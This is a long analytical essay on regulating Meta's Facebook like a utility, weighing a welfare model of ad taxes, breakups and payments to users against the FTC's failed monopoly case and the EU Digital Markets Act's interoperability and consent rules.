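The advertising tax resembles one that France adopted in 2019. If Facebook cared only about advertising revenue, a 3% tax would not change its behavior, because the same amount of advertising would maximize its revenue before and after the tax. But if Facebook also values users, the tax makes advertising less attractive relative to a larger network. In the model, Facebook cuts advertising, and its monthly revenue after tax falls by $383 million. The government collects $43 million of this, and the rest is revenue lost because Facebook shows fewer advertisements. Users gain about $159 million from seeing fewer advertisements and having more friends on the network.

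A tax on the number of users has the opposite effect. It would cost Facebook about 28 cents a month per user, which makes each user slightly less valuable to Facebook, so it shows slightly more ads. Consumer surplus falls, though the effects are tiny.

In the competition scenario, people can choose among many services like Facebook and still see posts from friends on all of them. Competition then drives advertising down to zero. Users gain about $807 million a month, but $1.79 billion in advertising revenue disappears, so they gain 45 cents for every dollar lost. Their dislike of the advertisements accounts for 20 cents of that, and the rest comes from being joined by people they like to have there, who are attracted by the lack of advertisements. Because users gain less than the revenue lost, total welfare falls unless the additional users have some further value to society.

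This is the conflict between consumer surplus and static efficiency described earlier, with advertising in place of a price. Like a monopoly price, Facebook's advertising keeps out some people who were worth serving. But the ads also bring in revenue and do little harm to the people who see them, so removing them all can destroy more value than it saves.

The state-owned Facebook would go further and spend money to attract users, giving up all its advertising revenue and running a deficit of about $60 billion a year. A private company focuses mainly on users who might leave, and overlooks much of what each user is worth to friends who would stay anyway. A government could take that benefit into account. Benzell and Collis estimate that the private company's oversight causes about half of what society loses from Facebook's market power, and that ordinary monopoly pricing causes the rest. That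 estimate depends on counting the shadow value, without which most of the $60 billion would be wasted.

Returning the advertising revenue to users produces the highest total welfare in both columns. The idea, often called "data as labor", is that users should be paid for their data and for looking at advertisements. Each would receive about $12 a month and still see the same advertisements, which annoy the average user only as much as losing about $2.30 would. The payment attracts more people to Facebook, which benefits their friends.

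The comparison with state ownership is not quite fair, though. Benzell and Collis assume that a dollar spent by the state-owned company improves Facebook only as much as removing a dollar of advertising would, which is worth about 20 cents to users, while a dollar paid to users under the other policy is worth a full dollar. Without this assumption, the best policy in the model would be unlimited advertising and unlimited payments, because each extra dollar of advertising revenue would cost users 20 cents and could be paid to them in cash. A real state-owned Facebook could keep the current advertisements and share the revenue with users, so the table doesn't show that private ownership would be better.

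### How much depends on the shadow value

A government that cared only about users would favor state ownership, followed by paying back the revenue and then competition. If it gave profits equal weight and ignored the shadow value, it would reject every policy except paying back the revenue and, narrowly, the per-user tax. Three of the seven policies raise total welfare if the shadow value is counted and lower it otherwise.

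The table also shows the minimum shadow value at which each policy raises total welfare. For competition, each additional user must be worth at least about $123 a month to society, beyond what that user and their friends gain. The minimum is about $110 for the advertising tax and $154 for state ownership. Paying back the revenue raises total welfare at any positive shadow value.

The shadow value is also in tension with how the model treats competition. If a user really is worth $207 a month for data and future sales, companies competing for users would pay people to join, and would raise the payment until most of the $207 went to users. But Benzell and Collis assume competition would push the price no lower than zero, so they may understate how much it would help users if the shadow value is real. If the shadow value is mostly an error in the model, competition still helps users but reduces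 total welfare.

### How much friends matter

Splitting Facebook in two causes the largest loss of total welfare in the table, 84.7%. Each new company has a monopoly over half the population, nobody can belong to both, and users of one cannot reach users of the other. People would lose about 61% of their connections, half because of the split and the rest because so many others would leave.

In a footnote, Benzell and Collis compare this scenario to the breakup of the Bell System. But that breakup came with connection rules that let people still call anyone in the country. The scenario is closer to what MCI's customers would have faced if the Bell companies had been free to refuse connections. It is evidence that any split should include a requirement to connect.

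The estimated loss is probably too large, even for a split without connections. The surveys asked what people would want in return for dropping particular groups of friends, and Benzell and Collis scaled up the answers until friends accounted for all of Facebook's value. Aral and colleagues later compared how much people with many and few connections valued each platform, and worked out what it would be worth to someone with none. They estimated that direct connections account for only about 24% of Facebook's value and as little as 8% of the value of the other networks they studied.

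If all of Facebook's value came from friends, someone who lost half of their friends would lose half the value. If friends account for 24% of the value, the same person would lose about 12%. The true loss from a split would be higher, since people also use Facebook for groups and posts by strangers, and a split would remove many of those too. The 24% is uncertain because the study could not vary people's friends at random. People who like Facebook may add more friends, in which case friends account for even less of the value.

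Weaker network effects would also reduce the benefits of the other policies. Each new user would attract fewer others, so a monthly payment or less advertising would raise consumer surplus by less than the table shows.

The result for separating Facebook from Meta's other apps rests on even less evidence. Benzell and Collis guessed that 5% of Americans use Facebook only because of its links with Instagram and would lose interest if the two were separated. They also assumed no benefit from competition between the separated companies. The negative result follows from these assumptions, so it is weak evidence of whether a real separation would help users.

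Stanford HAI's *Modeling Effective Regulation of Facebook* (2020) used its model to recommend that policymakers concentrate on redistribution rather than breaking up Facebook. But it compared payments that worked perfectly with breakups that failed, and did not test a breakup that created real competition.

### Costs, fake accounts and new products

The model assumes that serving another user costs nothing and treats advertising revenue as profit. Under competition or full repayment, the company would have no advertising revenue left to pay for its computers, engineers and moderators. The utility in the worked example had the same problem at a price of 20. A real version of either policy would have to leave the company enough revenue to operate, so users would gain less than the table shows.

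Fake accounts are a serious problem for payments to users. At $12 per account, someone who created 1,000 accounts could collect $12,000 a month. Tirole raised the same objection to paying people to join a new network. Facebook could check everyone's identity, but this would cost money and might put off people who care about privacy. Benzell and Collis acknowledge the problem but leave it out of their results.

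The figures are also old. *How to Govern Facebook* (Benzell and Collis, 2020) reported the same main results, so the 2022 version describes Facebook as it was in 2019, before TikTok took so much of people's time. Facebook's users may now find it easier to leave, which would make its monopoly less harmful and the gains from competition smaller.

The model's most important omission for utility regulation is innovation. Benzell and Chang (2023) extend the model to legal questions in *Evaluating Antitrust Remedies for Platform Monopolies*, but acknowledge that the model cannot compare how a monopoly and a competitive market would improve over time. They note that monopoly profits paid for research at Bell Labs and Xerox, but that a monopolist may also stop innovating or suppress newcomers' inventions.

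The static gains are small enough that differences in how quickly platforms improve could outweigh them. Competition raises consumer surplus by 6.6%. If the advertising-funded Facebook became 2% more valuable to users each year and its competitors did not improve, its users would be better off than users of the competing platforms by the fourth year. It would take until the ninth year for them to overtake users who received the advertising revenue. If competitors improved faster than a monopoly would, the initial gain would keep growing. The model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

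### If using Facebook does harm

The model assumes that people know what Facebook does for them and that every friend who joins makes it better. The experiments on self-control and on leaving TikTok together cast doubt on both assumptions. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model by the economist Richard Holden and other researchers in which some people join a network early to gain status. Once enough have joined, even people who dislike the network feel pressure to sign up. In the Facebook model, their joining would count as a benefit.

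Benzell and Chang reviewed the evidence on such harms and found it inconclusive. They cite an estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, but also a finding that social media explains at most 0.4% of the variation in people's well-being. They list possible harms to people who don't use Facebook, such as false news and political conflict, and benefits such as public health information, but do not quantify any of them.

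They conclude that someone who thinks the harms are large should prefer policies that shrink the network, such as a tax per user or a breakup. This would reverse much of the ranking. For instance, paying back the advertising revenue adds about 19 million users and raises total welfare by $384 million a month if the shadow value is ignored. The policy would make society worse off if each additional user caused more than about $21 a month in uncounted harm.

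Justifying the failed split would take far more harm. That policy removes about 34 million users and costs $4.9 billion a month, also excluding the shadow value, so society would have to gain about $146 a month from each person who left to break even. If friends matter less than the model assumes, the split would cost less but also drive fewer people away. A tax per user is a cheaper way to discourage use, although the small tax in the table barely changes the number of users.

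### Which policies a court could order

Congress would have to pass any tax, but a court can order damages. Benzell and Chang point out that a fine Facebook expects to pay regularly has the same economic effect as a tax. But courts cannot use antitrust cases to raise revenue in general, and the fine's effect would depend on whether it grew with Facebook's advertising or with its number of users.

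Courts can order a company to sell parts of itself. American law also lets the federal antitrust agencies challenge a merger years after they allowed it, so they can seek to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Benzell and Chang think a breakup would also require a duty to serve rivals on equal terms, and possibly continuing supervision. They describe how the Bell companies abused their local monopolies even after the 1984 breakup.

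A court could also order interoperability. The legal basis goes back to 1912, when the Supreme Court required a group of railways that controlled the terminals in St. Louis to share them with competitors. In 1983, a federal appeals court set out four conditions for such an order in MCI's case against AT&T. A monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable to duplicate it in practice, the monopolist must have refused the competitor access, and providing access must be feasible.

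The second condition raises an old question when applied to Facebook, which is whether a network of users can be a bottleneck in the way a telephone wire is. The fourth condition is also difficult, because a court would have to decide which posts, comments and contacts Facebook must share. The court could order Facebook to connect with other services, but it could not guarantee that as many competitors would follow as the model assumes.

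Payments to users would probably need legislation. Benzell and Chang imagine users forming a union that threatens to leave unless Facebook hands over its advertising revenue. They consider this the most promising policy for increasing Facebook's value to society, but doubt users would hold firm if Facebook threatened to leave instead. They cite California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that let Uber and Lyft keep treating their drivers as contractors. Users might have even less bargaining power than drivers, since the average user gains $79 a month from Facebook and would be holding out for $12.

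Better data could settle some of the disagreements about the model. Benzell and Chang propose that regulators require platforms to run experiments and report the results, much as bank regulators require stress tests. Facebook already shows no advertisements to a small random group of users, but this can't reveal how their friends respond, because those friends are scattered among hundreds of millions of other people. A regulator could ask Facebook to change the amount of advertising for whole towns. Comparing how many people joined or left in each town would give a direct estimate of the combined effect of advertising and friends, which Benzell and Chang had to infer from survey answers.

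## The monopoly case against Meta

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the next year, had paid $1 billion for Instagram in 2012 and $19 billion for WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both deals, but it now argued that Meta had bought the companies to protect a monopoly.

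Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks. The case matters for utility regulation because price control and access duties take years to set up, and they make little sense for a company about to lose its market position anyway. The trial made public a lot of Meta's private data on how people move between social networks.

To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power and kept it by some means other than offering a better product. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Boasberg ruled only on monopoly power.

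### Which services compete

The FTC said that Meta dominated a market for "personal social networking", which meant keeping up with friends and family. The FTC included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe in this market, but left out TikTok and YouTube, which it considered entertainment. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market, but the FTC argued that WhatsApp might have grown into a social network if Facebook had not bought it.

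Courts usually define a market by imagining that one company owns a group of products. If the company could profit by raising prices about 5% above the competitive level, those products form a market. If it would lose too many customers to another product, that product belongs in the market too. Because Facebook is free, the court had to ask whether the company would profit by making the service about 5% worse, for instance by adding advertisements. Boasberg acknowledged that none of the evidence measured this directly. He relied instead on how people use the apps and where they go when an app is unavailable.

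By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. Original posts from friends made up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's. Most of the time on both apps went to video, especially Reels, short videos by strangers that an algorithm selects for each user. In two years, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

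Boasberg attributed this mostly to users. People had moved their conversations to private messages and group chats, and on a given day only about 1 in 20 active Facebook users posted anything original to the feed. In an experiment, Facebook showed some people 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, and the time they spent on the app hardly changed. But when Meta withheld Reels from a group of Instagram users, those who had it spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't.

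The time people spend on something is an imperfect guide to how much they value it, since a friend's wedding announcement takes seconds to read and may matter more than an hour of videos. But Aral and colleagues' surveys also suggest that friends account for only a minority of Facebook's value.

### Where people went instead

John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran what Boasberg considered the best single test. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they used each app on their phones. After four weeks, he randomly chose some to receive $4 for every hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use over the next four weeks. The rest received a fixed weekly payment. Those he paid to cut back reduced their use by about two-thirds.

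YouTube gained more of this time than any other app, but people already spent a lot of time there and might have used it in any free hour. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. If YouTube took up 10% of someone's time beforehand and 20% of the time freed from Facebook, its ratio would be 2.

| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
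|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | |
| Facebook | | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

A market definition that includes Snapchat but leaves out TikTok and YouTube is hard to defend when both have higher ratios than Snapchat. But Instagram has the highest ratio in the table, which suggests that Facebook's closest substitute was a company it had bought.

Outages and bans provided further evidence.

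| Event | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018, 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India's ban on TikTok, 2020, after nine months | Time on Facebook rose over 60% and on Instagram 150% |
| Outage of Meta's apps, 2021, several hours | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025, about half a day | Time on Instagram rose 58% or 72%, depending on the measure, and on Facebook 10% or 12% |

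To estimate how much of the growth in India the ban caused, List compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban. In those countries, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose only about 25%. The ban therefore appears to have roughly doubled Instagram use. Some of the growth may have come from Reels, which Instagram introduced the same year.

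People who open Instagram when TikTok is down may only want more short videos. The FTC accepted that Meta might compete with TikTok for those viewers. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which competes with pet shops once it starts selling pet food but is still the only place to buy groceries. Boasberg answered that TikTok was already taking time from Facebook and Instagram before Meta launched Reels. Reels was also still new when Meta's apps went down in 2021, yet people turned to TikTok more than to Snapchat, so some of them must have been willing to watch strangers' videos in place of their friends' posts.

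It is less clear that enough people would do so to stop Meta from making its service slightly worse. Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026), supporting the FTC's appeal in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, object that an outage is like an infinite price increase. During a power cut, people might go to an air-conditioned cinema or light candles, but neither cinemas nor candle makers limit what an unregulated electricity company can charge. They also point out that List's participants spent the largest share of the time they cut from Facebook on web browsers, which nobody thinks belong in the market. Boasberg had set browsers aside because people use them to reach many different services.

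### Starting from a monopoly price

Salop and colleagues' main objection is that the court may have measured competition at a price that was already too high. In the worked example of a utility, the monopolist charges 60 and earns 1,600 before its fixed cost. If it raises the price by 5%, to 63, it loses three customers and earns 1,591, so a court might conclude that competition prevents it from raising its price. But with the same customers and the same alternatives, a 5% increase from the break-even price of 40 would have raised earnings from 1,200 to 1,276.

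Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that other wrapping materials competed with DuPont's cellophane. Customers did switch to them, but critics of the decision believe DuPont was already charging a monopoly price for cellophane.

Boasberg thought the fallacy made little difference here because users hardly react to advertisements, the main "price" that the FTC accused Meta of raising. People who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook, whereas Meta estimated that users who installed TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less. Salop and colleagues reply that one might expect the same 7% figure from a monopolist, which has no reason to cut advertising if doing so attracts so little extra use.

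The figure is consistent with either view, and Benzell and Collis could not determine from their model why Facebook shows so few advertisements. The cellophane fallacy also doesn't apply in the same way to the TikTok bans, because the evidence from the bans is how many people moved to Meta's apps. If those apps were already worse than they would have been under competition, fewer people should have moved to them.

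### Whether the free service got worse

The FTC also tried to prove monopoly power directly, by showing that Meta had made its apps worse. Ads' share of Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. Boasberg found that the ads had also become more relevant, since users were more likely to buy something after seeing one. He reasoned that Meta would always have shown as many ads as users would tolerate, so it could add more only once the ads had become less annoying. But a monopolist would do the same, so this reasoning can't show that the original number was competitive.

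His finding that advertisements do users little harm is better supported. When Meta offered Europeans ad-free versions, starting at €5.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users accepted. This agrees with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' experiment on advertisements.

The FTC's other evidence came from regular surveys in which Meta asks users whether they are satisfied with its apps and whether they think the apps care about them and are good for the world. The scores had fallen over the years. The Meta executive in charge of the surveys testified that they mainly measured the company's reputation. Scores rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely between countries where the apps were identical. Boasberg concluded that the scores revealed little about the apps' quality. But the largest fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal,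 which had exposed real weaknesses in Facebook's privacy protections.

Boasberg preferred to judge by what people did, and he took the extra time they spent on Reels as a sign that Meta was giving them what they wanted. Time spent is a reasonable measure of competition, because the companies compete for it and make money by showing ads during it, but it is a poor measure of consumer surplus, because people with self-control problems may spend time on Reels that they would rather spend elsewhere.

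The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether Meta's apps serve users well. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago, but he accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would be with more competition.

### A market of a few companies

With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta has about 30% of the time Americans spend in the market, far too little for a monopoly under American law. Boasberg considered YouTube's inclusion more debatable than TikTok's. Without YouTube, Meta's share was 54% by the FTC expert's estimate, and about 60% counting users instead of time. Courts have seldom found a monopoly at less than about 65% or 70%. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports stronger antitrust enforcement, argues in its brief that any share over half can be enough.

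A company can fall short of that threshold and still have few competitors. Suppose three identical companies served the customers in the worked example, each deciding how much to sell, and fixed costs were low enough for all three to survive. The price would be 40, well below the monopolist's 60 but still twice the cost of serving another customer. A fourth company would lower it only to 36. Users could still gain from regulation in such a market, but less than under a monopoly, and the regulator would have to control several companies.

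Meta's profits are inconclusive evidence of how much competition it faces. The company took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024, and its expected rate of return rose even as TikTok grew. The American Antitrust Institute takes this as a sign that TikTok does not constrain Meta. Boasberg drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if the profits came from a monopoly over sharing with friends, they should have fallen as Meta's apps moved into video.

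### Thirteen years after Instagram

Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, because the agency can seek an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. He wrote that personal social networking might have been a separate market when Facebook made the purchases, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. He did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in those years, or whether it bought the two companies to protect a monopoly.

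The FTC's supporters consider those years central to the case. In an email presented at trial, Zuckerberg agreed that one purpose of buying Instagram was to "neutralize a potential competitor". The American Antitrust Institute argues that a company without monopoly power would have no reason to spend billions removing one rival, since plenty of others would remain. Salop and colleagues warn that, under the ruling, a monopolist can benefit from delay by expanding into neighboring markets and prolonging the litigation until its original monopoly is hard to prove. This is a good argument for judging purchases early, but it doesn't show how much users lost, because nobody knows what Instagram would have become on its own.

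The FTC gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, it argued that the trial court should have assessed Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia supported the agency. Meta answered in August that the FTC's reading of the law was unprecedented, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The FTC was still pressing its case in October, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The appeals court has not yet ruled.

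The FTC says that Meta's monopoly began in 2011. If that is right, and if TikTok ended the monopoly between 2020 and 2025, it lasted between nine and fourteen years. That is long enough for a regulator to set a five-year price cap and renew it at least once. Thierer was right that a new service would challenge the leader, but TikTok did not displace Facebook the way Facebook had displaced MySpace, and Facebook still has more than 3 billion monthly users.

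A regulator who wrote detailed rules in 2012 for a feed of friends' posts would have had to rewrite them for a feed of videos. If Meta had needed permission for each new feature, as AT&T did for voice mail, Reels might have arrived years late, and TikTok would have faced less competition. This history is a reason to prefer rules that don't depend on what the product looks like, such as closer scrutiny when a dominant company buys a smaller one.

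A duty to connect rival networks would also do less for a feed that depends mainly on strangers' videos and a good algorithm. It could matter more for private messages, now the main way friends share things on Meta's apps. As early as 2018, Facebook users sent 63 messages for every post. Both sides left WhatsApp out of the market, so the trial did not test whether Meta has a monopoly in messaging.

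## The European Union's Digital Markets Act and Meta

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is the largest set of utility-style rules now binding on social networks. Meta has had to follow it since March 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces it. The Act applies without anyone having to prove that Meta holds a monopoly, whereas in the United States the FTC must prove this before a court will order any remedy.

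### Who has to comply

The Act applies to very large companies called gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it has had annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its first review of the Act, lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them. Meta is listed for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising business, and ByteDance for TikTok. The American case depended on whether TikTok competes with Instagram. That question hardly matters in Europe, because the thresholds are based on size and both companies exceed them.

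A size test is much quicker than an antitrust trial, but it can cover services that nobody depends on. Companies can therefore object, and the Commission has accepted seven of 15 objections outright. It exempted Gmail and Outlook partly because email uses open standards, so people can write to a Gmail user from any other email service.

The Commission did not release Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell things, from the rules until April 2025. In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled Marketplace's original designation but upheld Messenger's, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) reported that the Commission had not looked closely enough at whether businesses could still sell on Marketplace after Meta changed it. By then Meta had built systems to comply, "at substantial cost"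 according to Meta's compliance report (2026).

### The duties as utility rules

Most of the Act's duties resemble tools that utility regulators have used before.

| Utility tool | What the Act requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access duty | Makers of operating systems must let other companies use a device's features, and Google must share search data | Apple has to open nine iPhone features to other companies' watches, earbuds and similar devices |
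| Interoperability duty | Messaging services must connect with rivals that ask | WhatsApp and Messenger |
| Nondiscrimination rule | Gatekeepers may not favor their own services in rankings, and some must give businesses fair terms | Google removed some links to Google Maps, Shopping and Flights from its search results |
| Separation, in a mild form | Gatekeepers may not combine personal data across services without consent, or use business customers' private data to compete with them | People can keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate |
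| Number portability | Users can take their data with them | Facebook users can send posts or photos directly to other services, such as Dropbox |

The Act contains no general price control, but the Commission has to deal with prices in some cases. Gatekeepers must connect messaging services and hand over users' data for free, and Google must license its search data on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms.

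An access duty can achieve little when the data's owner designs the offer, as happened with Google's search data. Several rival search engines were interested, but the Commission found no meaningful uptake, and the rivals told the Commission they wanted more extensive and useful data. In January 2026 the Commission began a proceeding to specify what Google has to provide.

### Connecting WhatsApp to other services

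Article 7 of the Act is the closest modern equivalent of the rule that made the Bell companies connect MCI's calls. WhatsApp and Messenger must connect, free of charge, with any messaging service in the EU that asks, according to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*. No other service has this duty so far, and smaller services can choose whether to connect.

| Deadline | What Meta must offer |
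|---|---|
| March 2024, later for Messenger | Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people |
| September 2025 | Group chats |
| September 2027 | Voice and video calls |

A company that wants to connect its messaging app to WhatsApp signs an agreement with Meta, which publishes the terms in advance. The company's users can then message WhatsApp users who have switched on third-party chats. In Meta's preferred arrangement, the sender's app encrypts the message on the sender's phone and sends it straight to WhatsApp's server. The server forwards it, still encrypted, to the recipient's phone, which decrypts it. Meta requires the other company to use the Signal protocol, a widely respected encryption method, or something equally secure.

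The direct connection also helps WhatsApp catch spammers. Each outside user needs a separate connection, so a spammer can't send thousands of messages down one channel and pretend they came from different people. Other companies may put their own server between their users and WhatsApp, which gives them more control but gives WhatsApp less information about abuse.

Encryption protects a message only in transit. Meta points out that it cannot control what the other app does with a message after delivery, so people who use third-party chats have to trust a second company. Letting WhatsApp users decide whether to accept this risk is reasonable, but it makes the connection much less useful. Suppose someone on a small service has 50 friends on WhatsApp, and one in ten WhatsApp users has switched on third-party chats. That person can reach about five of those friends, whereas MCI's customers could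 reach everyone with a telephone.

Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named BirdyChat and Haiket as the first two services to connect with WhatsApp. BirdyChat combines messaging with tools for work, and Haiket specializes in voice messages, which it transcribes as people speak. The Commission counts both as having launched in November 2025, although Meta's March 2026 report described Haiket as still in testing. According to BirdyChat's help pages, its link works only on iPhones for now and does not reach WhatsApp numbers in Britain or Switzerland.

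The Commission did not report in its review how many people use the link, and considered it too early to judge the effect. Two start-ups have connected in two years, whereas Benzell and Collis assumed many competing networks in their model of interoperability. Other messaging companies have asked about connecting but have not done so.

Take-up may be low partly because people can already install several free messaging apps, which is why the FCC dropped its similar rule for AOL. But the link is also incomplete, since it doesn't yet cover calls and has covered group chats only since September 2025, although friends now do much of their talking there. The low take-up is therefore better evidence about a partial, optional connection than about a full one.

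The Act also required the Commission to consider extending the duty to social networks. A study it commissioned, completed in December 2025, found that connecting networks was technically possible, with varying difficulty, but that demand was mixed. In a survey across all 27 EU countries, consumers were more interested in using outside services on their existing network, such as a different company's content moderation, than in reaching people on other networks. Such services are closer to McNish's idea of competing apps built on Facebook's database than to telephone interconnection. The Commission decided that an extension would be premature.

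### How a dispute about consent became a dispute about price

Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get users' consent before it combines their personal data from different services. The gatekeeper must offer people who refuse a less personalized but otherwise equivalent version. Google, TikTok and LinkedIn introduced screens where users could refuse. In November 2023, Meta instead began offering a subscription without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. Anyone who wouldn't pay had to accept personalized advertisements or leave.

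Meta had some legal support for this. In July 2023 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about Facebook and data protection, that users who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (Lamb, 2025), written by a vice president in Meta's legal department, relies heavily on this ruling.

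The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024. That November, Meta cut the subscription price by about 40% and added a free option with less personalized advertisements.

| Date | Free of charge | Monthly subscription without advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Personalized advertisements | €9.99 on the web, €12.99 on phones |
| November 2024 | Personalized or less personalized advertisements | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 on phones |
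| January 2026 | The same, but Meta asks users to choose between them | Unchanged |

In April 2025 the Commission ruled that the original offer had broken the Act and fined Meta €200 million. The decision covers March to November 2024 and does not cover the free option Meta added later, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta* points out. The fine equalled about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue. The maximum, 10% of annual revenue, would have been around €15 billion.

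The law is about consent, but to judge whether people had consented freely, the Commission had to consider what it cost them to refuse. At €9.99 a month, someone who would pay only €5 to keep their data separate will agree to share it. Cutting the price to €5.99 changes the decision only for people who would pay between €5.99 and €9.99. The Commission objected to making people choose between paying and consenting at all, so the result in practice was a free version that uses less data. Meta may still charge for a version without advertisements and show advertisements in both free versions.

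Lamb complains that the Commission is forcing Meta to offer a service for free, whatever it costs, and that nobody expects this of telephone or broadband companies. The comparison is partly fair, because a traditional utility commission had to let a company recover its costs, while the Commission set a price of zero without estimating Meta's costs. According to Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, the Commission maintains that it need not consider a gatekeeper's profits unless the company applies for relief, claiming that its European business is no longer viable. But "free" overstates the burden, since Meta still earns money from the advertisements.

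How much the new option earns is disputed. Lamb reports that it uses almost 90% less data, and that its advertisements lead to 70% fewer purchases and similar actions on Meta's apps and 61% fewer elsewhere. He does not explain how Meta made the comparison, and people who choose less personalized advertisements may be people who seldom buy anything through advertisements anyway. He also reports that users close advertisements as irrelevant or repetitive almost 800% more often, but does not give the starting rate. If users had closed one advertisement in 10,000 before, they would now close about nine.

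The Commission found that many people refuse to let gatekeepers combine their data when they have the option. More than 45% refuse at some companies, and up to 90% do in some situations. Yet the FTC's trial showed that almost no European users took Meta's subscription, even though it also removes advertisements.

These figures allow a rough estimate of consumer surplus. Suppose 45% of Meta's users would refuse if doing so were free, and none would pay €5.99 a month to refuse. If the demand curve between those points is a straight line, the average person who refuses values being able to refuse at about €3 a month. The true figure is probably lower, because many people refuse by habit and would change their minds for a few cents.

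Suppose that each of these users brings Meta €6 a month from personalized advertisements and that advertisers pay in proportion to the purchases they get. If Lamb's figures are right, Meta loses between €3.66 and €4.20 for every user who gains €3, so the free option raises consumer surplus but lowers total value. If purchases instead fall by less than half, the free option raises both.

Critics still object to the new screens. Users first choose between subscribing and seeing ads, and those who accept ads then choose how personalized the ads should be. In Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), a group of critics asked the Commission in March 2026 to make Meta show all three options on the first screen. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the European Commission had promised to collect evidence on how many people choose each option, but it had no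 results to report in its April 2026 review. Its annual report in May, which it summarized in European Commission (2026), listed the original case as closed. Meta has appealed.

### What changed for users

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the Act has already made digital markets fairer and easier to enter. It lists many benefits to users but does not put a value on them. Most of its figures compare a company's results before and after a change, and many come from companies that wanted the change.

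The Act now requires Apple and Google to ask people which browser they want. The makers of the Aloha browser reported a 250% rise in new users, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. These are large increases from a small base, and they don't measure how much users benefited.

The evidence from app stores is more informative because the change was sudden and specific. Until 2024, Apple's own store was the only place to get iPhone apps. Epic Games, which opened a rival store, found that 65% of people who began installing it gave up. After Apple simplified the process in July 2025, that share fell to 25%. This suggests that a company required to grant access can make that access much less useful by adding a few steps.

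Google's search results are the clearest example of a rule that also made a service less convenient for users. To avoid favoring its own services, Google removed some links to Google Maps, so someone who looked up a restaurant might have to open the map separately. If this takes a person ten extra seconds a day, it adds up to about an hour a year. The loss is small for each person but large across hundreds of millions of people. It has to be weighed against whatever people gain from finding a better map or travel site that they would otherwise have missed.

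Businesses disagree about the effects. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid traffic from Google, and that small hotels and restaurants had lost 20% to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales. They blamed the new layout for sending customers to comparison and booking sites, which charge commissions that can raise prices. The comparison sites complained that Google still favored itself, and the Commission agreed in its preliminary findings in March 2025.

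The losses may be real, but the figures can't show that the Act caused them. In March 2025, Google introduced AI Overviews in the EU. These answer questions above the ordinary results, and publishers say they also reduce visits to other sites. A convincing study would compare European businesses and users with similar ones in countries where Google kept the old layout.

The Act may also help users by letting other companies build new things. Apple received 102 requests for access to features of its devices between May and December 2025. By its 2026 report it had released solutions for 22 requests, while Microsoft had released seven and Google none. One result is that an independent alarm clock app can now wake an iPhone user without keeping the screen on all night.

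### Products that arrived late

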